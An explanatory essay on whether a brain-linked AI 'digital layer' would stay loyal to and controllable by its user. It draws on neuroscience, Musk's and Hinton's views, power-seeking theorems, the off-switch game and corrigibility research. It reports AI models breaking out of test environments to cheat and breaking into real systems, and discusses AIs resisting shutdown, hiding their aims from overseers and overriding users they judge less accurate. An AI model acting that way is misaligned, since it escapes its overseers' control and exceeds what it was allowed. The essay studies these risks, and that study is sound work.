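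The brain itself may be the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By the same arithmetic, Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to about 6 bits per second.

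The senses take in vastly more information than we use to decide what to do next. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* sets out the calculation for one eye. Its 6 million cones, the cells that respond to colour, can each pass on about 270 bits per second, or some 1.6 billion in total. According to Scientific American, Zheng and Meister give the name "the Musk illusion" to the feeling that far more goes on in our minds than we can get out. They think Musk's own device would disappoint him, because a person with a million electrodes would still have to decide what to say. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* draws the same conclusion about telepathy with machines.

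In 2025 Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out the fast, unconscious control that keeps a person upright and holding a cup. The implant company Paradromics disputes Zheng and Meister's division between an "outer brain" that handles rich sensory data and an "inner brain" limited to 10 bits per second. It argues that sensation is an active part of conscious experience and that complex movement depends on constant feedback between the inner and outer brain. Paradromics has a commercial interest in high bandwidth. But its own Matt Angle accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second across many tasks, which is still far below a megabit per second.

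*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) helps sort out the dispute by distinguishing three amounts of information. The first is the data an implant records, which may be enormous. The second is the portion software can decode into brain states, such as a word the person is getting ready to say. The third, smaller still, is what the person would confirm she meant. More electrodes can increase all three, but probably not at the same rate. Jiang leaves open the possibility that people have a faster inner stream of plans that no experiment has measured.

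The gap between what software can decode and what a person means matters for Musk's proposal, because better implants will pick up words that someone decided not to say and actions that she prepared and then cancelled. Musk assured Urban that people's thoughts would stay private, saying "If you don't will it, it doesn't happen." But a dieter who wants cake and has decided against it wills only the decision. If the implant passes on only what she wills, the digital layer receives her decision, and her craving reaches it indirectly or not at all. Passing on the craving as well would give the layer the limbic signal that the analogy requires, but she would lose the privacy that Musk promised.

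A simpler reason to doubt that bandwidth makes for loyalty is that drives need hardly any of it. Suppose the brain can tell apart 16 levels of hunger, and the level changes once a minute. That's at most 4 bits a minute, or about 0.07 bits per second, which a person could enter on a phone. In Aponte's experiment, shining light on just 800 neurons was enough to make a mouse look for food. Hunger affects behavior because the rest of the brain responds to it, so more bandwidth wouldn't make a digital layer more loyal if it didn't respond to the signal.

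Musk's worry about boredom has the same weakness. Foresters look after trees for decades, even though trees can't talk to them. An AI that left because people were slow would have to prefer something else to serving them, so it would already have the kind of aim that the merger is supposed to prevent. A fast connection might still be of modest benefit to an AI that did want to serve people, since it would misunderstand them less often.

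### Whether the layer would be you

Musk might answer that loyalty is the wrong word, because the AI would be the person, and people don't need to be loyal to themselves. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defend a version of this idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman named Inga remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

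"The Extended Mind" suggests some conditions under which Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind. He always has it with him, can find things in it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and put the information there because he had once accepted it. Speed isn't a condition, so a slow notebook qualifies. This weakens the case for Musk's emphasis on bandwidth but supports his belief that a phone is already a third layer.

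Otto can safely trust his notebook because it has no aims. If a dishonest nurse changed an address in it, he would confidently set off for the wrong street, and the conditions that made the notebook part of his mind would also make him easy to fool. A superintelligent layer that met the same conditions could mislead its owner just as easily, because she would accept its suggestions as she accepts her own memories and rarely check them.

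It is also easy to make someone feel that an object is part of them. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid a volunteer's real hand behind a screen and brushed it in the same rhythm as a rubber hand that the volunteer could see. Many volunteers came to feel that the rubber hand was theirs. The brain seems to treat matching sights and touches as evidence of ownership, and a brain implant with good timing could supply many such matches.

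Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that she and her brain implant had become one. The implant, which she received in a trial, read her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. She could take medicine in time, and her confidence returned. Then NeuroVista, the company that made the implant, ran out of money, and she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to keep it.

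Leggett's device served her well, so her case counts in favour of implants. But feeling at one with the device didn't give her control over it, since the company decided whether she could keep what she regarded as part of herself. The Intrinsic Perspective mentions hundreds of blind people with failing eye implants whose makers have gone out of business. A company that runs a digital layer on its own servers would have even more power, because it could change the layer's aims in an overnight update without changing the user's feeling of ownership.

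### Building the ties into the machine

An engineer who modeled a digital layer on the brain might build in loyalty to the user from the start instead of adding it at the end. In the brain, signals from the body influence which options come to mind before the cortex has finished a plan, as Damasio argued from patients like Elliot. A digital layer could work in a similar way if signals about its user's motives shaped its processing at every stage, whereas a chat window only passes messages along. The layer might also have a part that did some of the work of the anterior cingulate cortex, by keeping a lasting record of what the user cares about, comparing the AI's plans with it, and stopping to ask the user when the two conflict.

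This idea is more promising than bandwidth because it at least concerns what the AI would do with the signal. It would probably catch errors that a tired user would miss. But somebody has to decide what goes into the record, and whether a craving, a considered wish or last week's mood should take priority when they conflict. Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems suggest a similar design with the same difficulty, since a very capable learner will pursue a slightly wrong goal if the engineers make a small error in specifying the drives.

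A design like this also wouldn't make the AI share its user's fate the way the cortex shares the body's. AI currently depends on people to run the power stations and make the chips. But a superintelligence that could do those jobs with machines might manage without any humans, even if its designers had copied every connection in the brain.

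## Whether a far more capable layer would stay subordinate

Musk himself now doubts that people can keep control of a superintelligence. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what relationship people should aim to have with a vast population of AIs. Musk said that there might one day be a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, and that it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control".

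In July, Elon Musk told the editor of The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He compared people to chimpanzees, which nobody would expect to be in charge of a far more intelligent species. He saw no way to stop AI's progress and had decided to "enjoy the ride". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarked that this attitude conveniently suits his interests, since his companies are building AI systems and robots.

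### Whether Musk has contradicted himself

In 2019 Musk used the brain as an example to argue that a less intelligent system can steer a far more intelligent one, but in 2026 he used chimpanzees to argue that it can't. These can't both be general rules. He can't explain the difference by saying that people won't understand what a superintelligence is doing, because he had also said that the limbic system doesn't understand what the cortex is doing.

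The two positions could be reconciled if Musk was talking about separate AIs in 2026, and people who merged with AI would share in whatever it controlled. But the merger is behind his own schedule. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he said that a brain interface should arrive before the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and events become very hard to predict, "or at least not long after it". *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he posted "We are in the Singularity". That year, a few dozen people had Neuralink implants, which they used mainly to control computers. Also, most of the intelligence Musk described to Patel would be in satellites and robots, and a person who had merged with a loyal AI of her own might still have no influence over those.

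Musk could also say that people don't need control if AI has the right values. He told Patel that AI should aim to understand the universe, which is the mission of his AI company, xAI. He reasoned that an AI with that aim would have to be curious and would find humanity's future more interesting than a planet full of rocks. Patel objected that people might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain very few extra robots and lose all the information about how people might develop. He admitted that these were "only probabilities".

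Patel also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while working for murderous governments. Musk answered that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. That may excuse some of them, but it doesn't explain why an AI that was good at physics would care about people.

An AI that kept people around because they interested it might treat them well, but it wouldn't be subordinate to them. In 2024 Musk called the wish to understand the universe "fairly cerebral", so his new hope rests on a goal that he doesn't attribute to the limbic system. His 2026 position is compatible with his modest 2019 hope that a digital layer would coexist peacefully with people, but it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer would serve their drives.

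### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says the only known case of a weaker mind directing a cleverer one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Musk would presumably offer the cortex as another case. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct.

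A mother's instinct to care for her young depends partly on the hypothalamus. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues destroyed a group of neurons near the front of the hypothalamus in mice, and both sexes became much worse at looking after pups. Males that have never mated usually attack pups, but when the researchers used light to activate these neurons, the males groomed the pups instead.

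Pups smell and sound the same to a male that attacks them as to one that grooms them, but the two males' brains respond differently. Hinton's precedent is therefore close to Musk's, since a mother's cortex also serves a drive in her own hypothalamus. But her drive is directed at someone else, which makes it a better model for AI, and adoptive parents show that it can work without shared genes. The machine would need such a drive inside it, and a faster connection to a human brain would not provide one.

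"Controlled" is too strong for the baby's influence. A mother responds to her baby's cries, but she also holds him still for a vaccination while he screams. She serves him by making his welfare her own aim, and she mostly decides what it requires. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. The same article calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. People who could not dismiss their AI would also have no remedy if it cared for them badly.

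Mothers do not always protect their young. Golden hamsters commonly eat some of their newborn pups, apparently to reduce the litter to a size they can raise. Natural selection favoured mothers who left many descendants, which does not require protecting every pup. A human child also catches up with its mother in ability within about twenty years, whereas the gap between people and AI would probably keep growing.

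Nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into AI. Hinton says evolution built it into mothers, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, and Entrepreneur reports that he has admitted he doesn't know how engineers could do the same. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is an early attempt with neural networks. It interprets his idea to mean that care must come before the machine's own reward and should last even after the machine has learned things its "mother" never knew.

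Hinton answers the worry that a superintelligence would remove its maternal instinct by saying that most AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want people to die. Bostrom's point that agents usually protect their final goals supports him. But that point helps only if the AI really cares about people to begin with, and has not merely behaved in a caring way during training.

### A leader with cleverer staff

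Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks the fear of losing control is misplaced. He points out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves. Harrison Dupré quotes him in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* as saying that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes future AI as a staff of diligent research assistants and says that people "will still be their boss".

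A clever adviser usually stays subordinate because she wants to keep her salary and reputation, her boss can dismiss her, and the law and her colleagues restrain her. These restraints depend on her being roughly as powerful as everybody else, and they can fail when subordinates become much stronger than their leader. The sultans of Egypt relied on Mamluks, slave soldiers trained from boyhood to be loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks overthrew the dynasty, and they ruled Egypt until 1517.

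LeCun also compares scientists' relationship with AI to a professor's relationship with a PhD student. But he adds that a PhD is meant to make the student independent, and he doesn't want that for AI.

LeCun's proposal relies on the AI's design rather than on salaries or the law. The AI could act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in limits. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, these limits would include subservience, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun regards these limits as the machine's equivalent of animal drives.

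The rule about the knife looks feasible, since cameras can detect a person nearby. Empathy is much harder because no sensor measures it. Engineers would need to train a network to estimate how people are feeling, and the AI would then work to get high scores from that network. If the network gave high scores whenever people looked calm, the AI could score well by sedating them. A more capable AI would find more ways to exploit such errors.

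Byrnes argues that LeCun's published design leaves this problem unsolved. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies that some changes to the design might solve it, but recommends studying the design even if nobody expects it to work. So LeCun has described what the machine's drives should achieve, but the difficult part, writing them, remains to be done.

### People and chimpanzees

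When Patel pointed out that people don't try to expand the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that people have at least created protected areas for them, and have chosen not to exterminate them although they could. This is true, but wild chimpanzees are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests. For decades American laboratories also infected captive chimpanzees with diseases such as hepatitis. The US National Institutes of Health ended its support for invasive chimpanzee research in 2015, after people had changed their minds about it, but the chimpanzees had no say in the research or in the decision to stop supporting it.

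Humans never served chimpanzees, and helping other apes gave them no evolutionary advantage. Musk's comparison therefore shows what can happen when the more capable party has no tie to the weaker one. People choose how an AI is trained, though, so it could start with aims that favour them. The comparison is a good warning about an AI whose aims are unrelated to people's, but it can't show that every superintelligence would have such aims.

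### What happens in the brain as ability grows

The human brain provides some evidence about what happens as the gap in capability between layers widens. The cortex has probably changed little in the past 50,000 years, but people now know far more about how their drives work. Someone who wants to lose weight can now take a drug that makes her less hungry, whereas for most of history people could only resist their hunger.

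In 2021 John Wilding and colleagues published a trial of one such drug, semaglutide, in 1,961 adults who were obese, or overweight with a related health problem. Those who injected it weekly lost an average of 14.9 percent of their body weight over 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent with a placebo. The drug acts partly on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Scientists used their cortexes to find a way to weaken a drive that, according to Musk, the cortex exists to satisfy.

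A defender of Musk could reply that people take semaglutide to be healthy or attractive, and that these wishes come from other drives. That may be true, but once people could alter their drives, some became less secure than others. Patients weakened their appetite because they regarded it as a nuisance, while hardly any of them would take a drug to stop loving their children.

A superintelligent layer might be able to change its own aims much more easily than people can change theirs. If its final aim were to satisfy its owner's wishes, it would have good reason to keep that aim. But if it experienced those wishes much as we experience unwanted hunger, as an obstacle to what it cared about, greater ability would give it more ways to get rid of them.

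### Why a loyal AI might still seek power

Hinton's fear that AI will try to stay alive and gain control doesn't assume that AI would enjoy power. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off. Without special precautions, it would also try to stop anyone from changing its goal and to get more computers, which would help it play better. Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* and called such aims instrumental because they help achieve almost any other goal.

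The argument also applies to loyal machines. Suppose a digital layer's only final aim is to keep its owner content. More money, more computing power and a backup copy of itself would all help it do that. If the owner decides to have it removed, and it predicts that she would be less content without it, this aim gives it a reason to prevent the operation.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues, proved a mathematical version of part of this claim. For example, an AI might have to choose between letting people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, it will prefer to stay on 99 times out of 100.

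The weakness is the assumption that the AI's goals are in effect drawn at random. Developers try to choose goals that people will like, though they don't always succeed. The theorem also concerns perfect decision-makers, which training doesn't produce. Turner himself has since warned against using it to predict how trained systems will behave.

Philosophers have reached mixed conclusions. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that agents with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and keep more options open, but thought this only weakly supported Bostrom's fears. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that the claim has some truth but often predicts little unless one knows the agent's goals. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which is worrying here because a superintelligence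 is the agent most likely to have such a chance.

LeCun objects that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate, which people have because they evolved in groups with hierarchies. He is probably right that a machine wouldn't inherit this wish by accident. But a machine could still harm people while pursuing another goal, as a builder who drains a pond harms the frogs without wishing to dominate them.

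Byrnes takes a position between these. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says that an AI with strong preferences about the distant future will seek resources and resist interference, because power gained now can help it get what it wants later. An AI without such preferences might be safe, but he thinks it would achieve little and lose out to a competitor's less cautious product. People have both kinds of preferences, since they save for retirement but also keep promises that bring them no benefit. Byrnes thinks AI could have both too, but that somebody still has to work out how.

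AI models have broken into other computers as a step towards an unrelated goal at least once. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had hacked out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. The incident shows that even a trivial aim can lead to a break-in, but not that the models wanted to survive or to rule anyone.

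### When deferring to people stops making sense

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described an AI that would have a reason to let people switch it off. Its goal is to satisfy its user's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. If the user reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the AI's plan is bad.

A simplified example shows when this works. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to the user if it is good for her, −10 if it is bad, and 0 if she stops it. Let p be the probability, by the AI's own estimate, that the plan is good, and let q be the probability that the user judges the plan correctly. The expected values are:

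value of acting without asking = 10 × (2p − 1)

value of letting the user decide = 10 × (p + q − 1)

| AI's confidence in the plan (p) | User's accuracy (q) | Acting without asking | Letting the user decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 75% | 9 | 7 |

Letting her decide is better only if q is greater than p, meaning that she judges the plan better than the AI does. In every row of the table, the AI is perfectly loyal and wants only what is good for her. But as its judgement improves and hers stays the same, its loyalty gives it an increasingly strong reason to ignore her.

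A brain implant could end the digital layer's subordination sooner. The user's main advantage over the layer is that she knows what she wants, but Musk hopes to give the layer a detailed view of her brain. If it could read her wishes as well as she can, there would be less reason for it to wait for her approval.

Designers could instead try to make the AI accept correction whether or not it expects the correction to be wise. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues examined this in *Corrigibility* (2015). One idea they studied was to adjust the AI's goal so that the AI is indifferent to whether anyone presses the off switch. But an indifferent AI has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any new AI it designs. They found no fully satisfactory solution.

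The growing gap therefore affects the four kinds of service differently. People's command over the AI weakens, partly because a more capable AI may have better reasons to disobey. However capable it became, the layer could still benefit people and keep their welfare as its final aim, but this would depend almost entirely on whether its training gave it the right aim.

### What human values suggest about training

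Quintin Pope and Alex Turner find the human brain reassuring on this point. *The shard theory of human values* (2022) starts from much the same picture as Byrnes's, in which the cortex learns almost everything and simple innate circuits reward it. When a baby tastes juice and finds it rewarding, the reward strengthens whatever her brain was doing just beforehand, such as making her reach for the cup. After many repetitions, she has a lasting tendency to seek out juice when it is nearby. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard, and think that adult values grow out of many shards formed in different situations.

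*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes what a person values without becoming the thing she values. Most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding, and most of them avoid it, partly because they foresee that it would change what they care about. If rewards simply taught people to seek more reward, they would be eager to try it.

Pope and Turner conclude that people are good evidence about how to give a mind values. Genes can't contain a description of a particular grandmother, yet billions of children have come to love theirs through a few crude rewards and some experience. Such love often lasts. A woman of forty may still love the sister she loved at four, although she is far more capable now. This is one of the few cases in which anyone has seen an aim survive a large increase in ability.

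Byrnes draws a much more worrying lesson from a similar theory. He agrees that rewards shape values, so he thinks everything depends on getting the rewards right. An engineer who builds an AI on the brain's principles will have to write a reward function, the code that determines what counts as good or bad for the machine. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that would make the AI care whether people live or die, and he expects an AI with the wrong one to be callously indifferent.

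Some people have little concern for others despite an ordinary upbringing. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied seven-year-old twins in England and Wales, and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest to genes. This fits Byrnes's view that kindness depends on particular innate drives, though a twin study can't show whether the genes act on rewards or on something else. Pope and Turner could point out that most children come to care about others, but those children all inherited human reward circuits, which evolution had millions of years to adjust. The disagreement is about how closely an AI's rewards would have to resemble ours, which nobody has tested.

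Byrnes also doubts that a good upbringing would be enough. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour while she lives at home, but after she moves to a distant city she keeps only the habits that suit her there. A brain-like AI would keep learning too, so he thinks its reward function and the real world would eventually matter much more than its early training.

Engineers now deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train a system, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for quite a while and then fail suddenly. A good enough planner would foresee that the engineers might switch it off and plan for that. It might hide its aims until it was too late to correct them.

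If Pope and Turner are right, training could give a digital layer a lasting concern for its owner before anyone connected it to her, and the layer might keep that concern without further rewards from her brain. If Byrnes is right, using her limbic signals as a reward would be dangerous, because nobody can say what aims a superintelligence would develop from them. It might come to care about her, or only about producing the signals.

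### What trained AI models have shown so far

Today's language models provide some direct evidence on whether trained aims carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave itself, a situation quite different from giving advice.

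Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score on that test but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits, which shows that a good score can be misleading. These results are encouraging for Pope and Turner, because they suggest that a model can apply the right lessons well beyond the situations in which it learned them.

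Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found a method that generalised and one that didn't, but Lindsey's summary is the better guide to how reliable such training usually is. In September, Anthropic had also reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

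Byrnes thinks language models are poor evidence about brain-like AI. He says they get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, which makes them more likely to follow instructions sensibly. An AI that learned mainly from rewards would not have that advantage. But the distinction is becoming less clear now that rewards also play a large part in training language models.

### From separate models to a merged layer

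A digital layer would probably begin as a separate model that a company had already trained, so evidence from today's models is relevant. If developers can't give a model aims that hold up in an unfamiliar test, connecting it to a brain won't fix that. Success with today's models would be weaker evidence, because a layer that kept learning from its owner for decades would change in ways that no test before its release could cover.

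That is a problem for both safeguards Musk now favours. He told Patel that engineers need something like a debugger for AI, to trace a mistake or deception to its origin inside the model. He also wants rival companies to spend a week or two examining each other's models before release. Byrnes objects to relying on the first kind of safeguard because an AI that keeps learning would need repeated inspections, and a company that kept pausing its AI for them might lose to one that didn't. If the layer were merged with a person's brain, inspectors would also see a record of that person's thoughts.

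When Claude gives bad advice, the user can compare it with what she wanted before she asked. A layer connected to the circuits behind her motivation could change what she wanted, and experiments on models separate from her brain can't reproduce that. The closest evidence is the man whose brain stimulator gave him a passion for Johnny Cash, but the stimulator had no aims of its own.

Researchers could study the problem on a small scale before anyone builds a superintelligent layer. They could ask patients what they hoped to gain from a brain stimulator, give a modest AI limited control over it, and let independent doctors judge the results. They could then repeat the trial with a more capable AI and see whether it kept to the patients' original wishes or found easier ways to satisfy the patients. A good result might not hold for a superintelligent layer, because it would come from systems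 that the doctors could understand and switch off.
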